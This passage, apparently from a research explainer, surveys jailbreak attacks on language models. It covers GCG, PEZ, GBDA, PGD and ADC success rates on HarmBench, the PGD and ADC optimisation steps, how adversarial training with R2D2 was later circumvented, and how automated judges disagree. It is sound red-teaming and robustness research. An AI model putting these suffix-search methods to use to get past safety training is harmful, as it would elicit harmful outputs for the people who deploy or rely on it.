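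The team therefore trained a judge by tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B to reproduce GPT-4's labels on thousands of replies. They repeated this 15 times, each time adding the cases on which the two models disagreed. The finished judge agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. It counts any clear attempt to comply as a successful attack, even if the answer contains mistakes, so a model isn't rated safer for answering badly.

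### Three older methods did no better than asking

The four older programs in HarmBench are universal triggers, AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ. Mazeika and colleagues adapted all four with insights from GCG, as Zou and colleagues had done in July 2023, so that each searched for a suffix to place after a harmful request. They left out ARCA because its published code did not work well on targets longer than a few tokens, and a target that agrees to a request and restates it is longer than that.

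The table shows the percentage of the 200 standard requests on which each attack succeeded. The last row shows the result of sending the requests with nothing added.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90.0 | 34.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 75.5 | 17.0 |
| Universal triggers | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| PEZ | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| GBDA | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Request sent unchanged | 21.5 | 0.0 |

Vicuna complied with 21.5% of the requests when nobody attacked it, so PEZ's score of 18.2% is no evidence that its search helped. The same is true of GBDA and universal triggers. All three scored two to five points below the no-attack rate, but with 200 requests, gaps that small could easily be chance.

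Zephyr 7B, which its developers tuned to be helpful but did not train to avoid harmful answers, complied with 83.0% of the requests when they were sent unmodified. PEZ had a success rate of 79.6% and GBDA 80.0%, so a reader who did not see the last row could wrongly conclude that both were powerful attacks.

Universal triggers, GBDA and PEZ, the three weakest methods, made a difference on a few fragile models but added very little on the others. Koala 13B complied with 29.5% of the plain requests, but with 71.7% after GBDA and 75.5% after universal triggers, not far below the 83.0% that GCG reached. Across the 19 open models on which all five methods ran, the average success rate was 69.1% for GCG, 54.9% for AutoPrompt, 35.7% for universal triggers, 34.0% for GBDA and 32.2% for PEZ, compared with 29.6% for plain requests.

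Their failures are therefore poor evidence of robustness. GCG's score shows that working suffixes existed for at least 90% of the requests to Vicuna, but the three programs got the model to answer hardly any requests that it would not have answered anyway. AutoPrompt was a serious attack on Vicuna but reached only half of GCG's success rate on Llama 2, so a tester who had only AutoPrompt would again have overestimated the difference between the models.

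### What the training contributed

Every attack in the table did worse on Llama 2 Chat than on Vicuna, and so did the attacks that don't search over tokens. Handwritten jailbreaks worked on 47.5% of requests to Vicuna and 0.1% of requests to Llama 2 Chat. TAP, in which one language model keeps rewording the request until another complies, worked on 67.3% and 5.5%, respectively.

HarmBench's comparison of Vicuna and Llama 2 is cleaner than the June 2023 comparison of LLaMA and Vicuna. HarmBench used Vicuna 1.5, which LMSYS built from Llama 2, so both models started from the same pretrained family. Both are chat models, so the difference in results cannot come from learning to hold a conversation. LMSYS tuned Vicuna on example conversations, while Meta added RLHF and several rounds of training on the results of human attacks. An attack program's failure on Llama 2 therefore reflects Meta's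 training as well as the program.

Model size mattered much less. Mazeika and colleagues compared six families of models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family. GCG succeeded on 34.5% of standard requests to the smallest Llama 2, 28.0% of those to the middle one and 36.0% of those to the largest. Robustness differed widely between families, but the size trend that Ganguli and colleagues had reported for RLHF models did not appear. The one exception in HarmBench was copyrighted text, which the largest models reproduced more often, possibly because smaller models cannot recall it.

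### Relaxations that survive rounding

GBDA and PEZ, the two older programs that run gradient descent on continuous values, were the two lowest-ranked searches on Vicuna. Two methods from 2024 show that gradient descent still works on text if the search deals with the rounding problem, which is that a good blend of tokens may have no good real token near it.

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* adapts the standard image attack, PGD, to a table of token weights like the one in GBDA. GBDA passes its table through a softmax and adds random noise. PGD changes the weights directly and repairs them after every step:

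1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, and take a step that should lower the loss.
2. In each row, subtract the same amount from all the weights and set any negative ones to zero, choosing the amount so that the row adds up to 1.
3. If a row is still spread over too many tokens, push it towards fewer.
4. Round each row to its heaviest token, run the model on the resulting real text and record the loss.
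5. At the end, return the best real text found at any step.

Suppose a row covers three tokens and a gradient step leaves it at (0.7, 0.4, −0.1). Subtracting 0.05 from each weight and setting the negative result to zero gives (0.65, 0.35, 0), which adds up to 1. The third token now has no weight, which a softmax cannot produce because it gives every token some weight. In one attack on Falcon 7B, the repairs narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about ten.

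For the third step, PGD measures how spread out a row is with the Gini index:

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_V²)

A row with all its weight on one token has G = 0. The row (0.65, 0.35, 0) has G = 0.455. If the limit on G at that point in the search is 0.32, PGD moves the row directly away from the even split (0.5, 0.5, 0) until it reaches (0.8, 0.2, 0), which has G = 0.32. The pressure toward a single token rises at the start of the search and then goes up and down in cycles.

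The fourth step guards against a search that succeeds only on blends of tokens. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which reuses PGD, adds a check that converts the rounded tokens into text and back into tokens before scoring them, since a user can only type text. It also caps the size of the gradient at each position so that one extreme value does not distort later steps.

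With 60 seconds of computing per request, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests to Vicuna, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%, as judged by a list of refusal phrases. PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel, so the 60 seconds is each request's share of the total time. GBDA and PGD ran at almost the same speed, and the team tried 128 settings for each, so neither speed nor a lack of tuning explains GBDA's lower rate. Most of PGD's improvement over GBDA came from replacing the softmax and noise with direct changes to the weights. The push towards fewer tokens lowered the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, a difference within the margin of error.

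Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, explain why a softmax might hinder the search. The gradient for each token's score is proportional to the token's current weight, so, other things being equal, a token with a weight of 0.001 gets a gradient 500 times smaller than one with a weight of 0.5. Once a token's weight is close to zero, the search can hardly raise it again.

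Their own method, ADC, also changes the weights directly. It limits how many tokens may share a position, and the limit depends on how the attack is going:

tokens allowed per position = e^(number of target tokens the model still gets wrong)

With ten wrong tokens the limit is about 22,000, which is almost no limit. With two it is about seven, and with none it is one, so every position holds a real token. The search can therefore explore widely while it is failing and has little left to round once it is close to success.

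The limit made a large difference on Llama 2, the harder model. When Hu and colleagues fixed it at one, two or three tokens throughout the search, the success rates were 29.0%, 62.3% and 0.0%, compared with 96.2% for the changing limit. On Vicuna, any limit above one token gave at least 98%. ADC also depends heavily on momentum, a running average of past gradients that keeps the search moving in a consistent direction. Without momentum, its success rate on Llama 2 was 4.0%, and an experimenter could reasonably have concluded from that result that the relaxation was useless or the model robust.

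A combined version, which switches to GCG for the last 100 steps if ADC has not succeeded, needs at most two thirds of GCG's computation. On HarmBench's standard requests, with the same judge, it succeeded on all requests to Vicuna 7B and 92% of those to Llama 2 7B. GCG's 34.5% on Llama 2 therefore meant that it had found a working attack for at most 38% of the requests that had one. The two models were 55.5 points apart under GCG but 8 points apart under the combined attack. Meta's training had made working inputs much harder to find on Llama 2 but had removed few of them.

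In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason for the difficulty. They observe that Llama 2 concentrates its probability on very few wordings, which makes it hard to force the model to begin its reply with any particular words. They instead search for prompts that lead to any reply with the intended meaning, and report an average success rate of 99.71% on 26 open models.

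### Thirty-three methods with the same computing

In July 2023, PEZ and GBDA had used less than a tenth of GCG's computing, so it was unclear whether they failed because of their methods or their smaller budgets. *Claudini*, first published in March 2026 and later revised, compares 33 methods at an equal budget. Each method had 15 input tokens to make a model write ten randomly chosen tokens. The test has a known answer, because the ten target tokens fit in the input with five left for an instruction to repeat them.

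Each attack could use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, with a backward run counted as twice the work of a forward run. For a model with seven billion parameters, that allows nearly 300,000 forward runs, slightly more than GCG's original budget. The same limit is enough for about 95,000 steps of GBDA or PEZ, each with one forward and one backward run, up from 8,000 in July 2023. The team removed everything specific to jailbreaking, such as penalties for refusals, and kept only the search for the target string.

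The table gives the average loss over five open models and the results on two of them. Lower is better.

| Method | Five models | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods designed by AI agents (two tied) | 1.85 | 4.17 and 4.49 | 0.67 and 1.41 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 4.15 | 1.78 |
| PGD | 4.44 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.63 | 0.27 |
| ARCA | 7.11 | 9.51 | 1.28 |
| Universal triggers | 8.23 | 8.12 | 4.73 |
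| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | 7.55 | 6.47 |
| GBDA | about 11 | 12.15 | 7.08 |
| PEZ | about 11 | 10.86 | 3.66 |

The losses make sense only as averages per target token. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of 10.4 per token. GBDA and PEZ ended above that on Llama 2 even after about 12 times as many steps as in July 2023, so they did no better than uniform guessing. At least on this task, they failed because of how they work rather than because they ran for too few steps.

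GCG did far better but still poorly. Its loss of 4.43 per token means a probability of about 1.2% for each token, or around one in 10¹⁹ for all ten. GPT-5.5, one of the AI agents the team had asked to invent better attacks, noticed that the search could start from a text containing the target. This method had a loss of 0.04 on held-out targets for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 7.62 for GCG. The team excluded it from the main comparison because it was not a better search, but the result confirms that inputs with almost no loss existed and that the published searches had not found them.

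The ranking also varied from model to model. ARCA, which HarmBench had left out, beat GCG on both Gemma models, scoring 3.75 against 5.04 on the seven-billion-parameter model and 1.28 against 1.78 on the smaller one. Its lead on the larger model may be due to chance, because its results there varied so much between targets. ARCA did much worse than GCG on Qwen and both Llama models, which fits the complaint that it does poorly on longer targets. PGD and ADC matched GCG on average, but ADC did worse than GCG on Llama 2 and far better on the small Gemma. The agents' best methods had the lowest average by a wide margin, but did no better than GCG on Llama 2.

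One of the two winning methods is a refined version of ADC. It uses the same idea as GBDA, adjusting a table of token weights by gradient descent, and that idea also produced one of the worst searches in the test. GBDA's failure in 2023 was therefore weak evidence against the idea.

These figures measure how well a method forces an exact string, not how well it jailbreaks a model. The team warns that a method that ranks poorly here is not necessarily weak, because it may depend on features that do not carry over to random strings, such as a focus on the first word of the reply. A random search without gradients ranked low, below PEZ and GBDA, with an average loss of 12.33.

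Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, had used that search to jailbreak nearly every model they tried. The search changes a few neighbouring tokens in a suffix and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with one chosen word, such as "Sure". On Llama 2 7B, a handwritten template alone never worked on their 50 requests. Adding the search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. *Claudini* removed the template and the suffix taken from an easier request, and set a target of ten random tokens instead of one likely word.

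### A model trained against GCG

Jain and colleagues had found adversarial training impractical in 2023 because running a fresh GCG attack at every training step took too long. Mazeika and colleagues got around this by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and, at each step, improving eight of them with only five rounds of GCG. The team updated these attacks as the model changed instead of starting each one from scratch. Every 50 steps, they replaced a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

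The training added two terms to the usual loss on ordinary conversations:

loss = −log(1 − p(target)) − log p(refusal)

Here p(target) is the probability that the attacked model begins the harmful reply, and p(refusal) is the probability of a fixed refusal. The first term penalizes the model when an attack is close to working, and the second trains it to write the refusal instead. Training took 16 hours on eight graphics cards. The resulting model, R2D2, started from the same base model as Zephyr 7B, so Zephyr shows roughly what R2D2 would have been like without the new training.

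| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 79.5 | 0.0 |
| PEZ | 79.6 | 0.1 |
| GBDA | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 83.4 | 5.2 |
| TAP (rewording) | 83.0 | 76.5 |
| Request sent unchanged | 83.0 | 1.0 |

The figures are again percentages of the standard requests. An evaluator who tested only with token searches, old or new, would have seen almost all zeros. The evidence for robustness would also have looked much stronger than it did for Vicuna in June 2023, because GCG was known to be a strong attack. If the evaluator started with a 50% belief that no input would work for a given request, and took GCG's 90.5% on Zephyr as its chance of finding a working input when one exists, then by Bayes' rule GCG's failure would raise that belief to 91%. However, TAP found a working input for 76.5% of the requests.

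The calculation is wrong because an attack's strength depends on the model it targets. R2D2 was trained directly against GCG, and GCG could no longer reach a low loss on it. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that this training made the model more robust against a wide range of attacks, and every attack they ran did worse on R2D2 than on Zephyr on the standard requests. But they noted that the gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, including TAP, and suggested that developers may need to train against several kinds of attack.

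Token searches also still had some success, with the combined version of ADC succeeding on 26.5% of the same requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues, writing about two months after HarmBench appeared, first reached only 12% with their usual template, random search and a favorable starting point. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one layout, a request followed by a suffix. A different kind of prompt raised the rate to 90%, and adding random search raised it to 100%, though on their own 50 requests and with GPT-4 as the judge. The new prompt was less effective on Llama 2, and no single attack worked well on every model they tested. They conclude that testing with even a large fixed set of attacks, such as HarmBench's, can substantially overestimate robustness.

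### How studies decide that an attack worked

All of these percentages depend on a judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 76 papers on provoking language models into harmful behaviour. Of these, 66 reported attack success rates, but only five defined harm in their own terms, and 23 gave no definition. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an existing judge.

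Wan and colleagues then compared different judges on the same replies. They attacked Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with GCG on 520 AdvBench requests each, and one of them labelled all 1,040 replies by hand under a written rule. They also gave the replies to eight automatic judges, including a list of refusal phrases, HarmBench's trained judge, OpenAI's moderation service and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions.

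GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, according to the human labels. The eight automatic judges gave rates between 1.9% and 7.7%. All eight labeled 918 of the replies as failures and 10 as successes. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes the human reader found.

The phrase list counted 27 replies as successes that the human reader did not, and missed seven that the reader did count. HarmBench's judge mostly undercounted, missing 21 of the 48 successes and adding six. Many of its misses were replies to requests for misinformation. The success rate also depended on the scoring threshold. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5 under one set of instructions, counting every reply rated 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only those rated 5 gave 1.3%.

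Differences between judges can reverse a conclusion. HarmBench's judge made Llama 2 look more vulnerable than Llama 3, with rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, though that gap could be due to chance. OpenAI's service gave the opposite order, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

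The study is limited by its reliance on one person's labels and by its short GCG runs, which rarely succeeded because they used a fortieth of the usual number of tests. Wan and colleagues also judged 1,040 replies to an attack that edits the model's internal calculations to suppress refusals. All eight judges found that this attack succeeded far more often than the short GCG runs, though their success rates for it on Llama 3 ranged from 65.8% to 97.1%.

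Comparing figures from different papers is therefore risky. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B was 56% in July 2023, 34.5% in HarmBench and 4.2% in Wan and colleagues' test. These three tests used different requests, judges and amounts of computing. GBDA's rate on versions of Vicuna 7B was 4% in July 2023, 16.3% in HarmBench and 40% in the PGD paper.

Comparisons within HarmBench are safer because one judge scored every reply, though that judge may be stricter with some models than with others. On Vicuna, a different judge could easily change the order of GBDA, PEZ and the plain request, which are within six points of each other. The gap between PEZ and GCG is 72 points, more than twice the largest disagreement among the eight judges.
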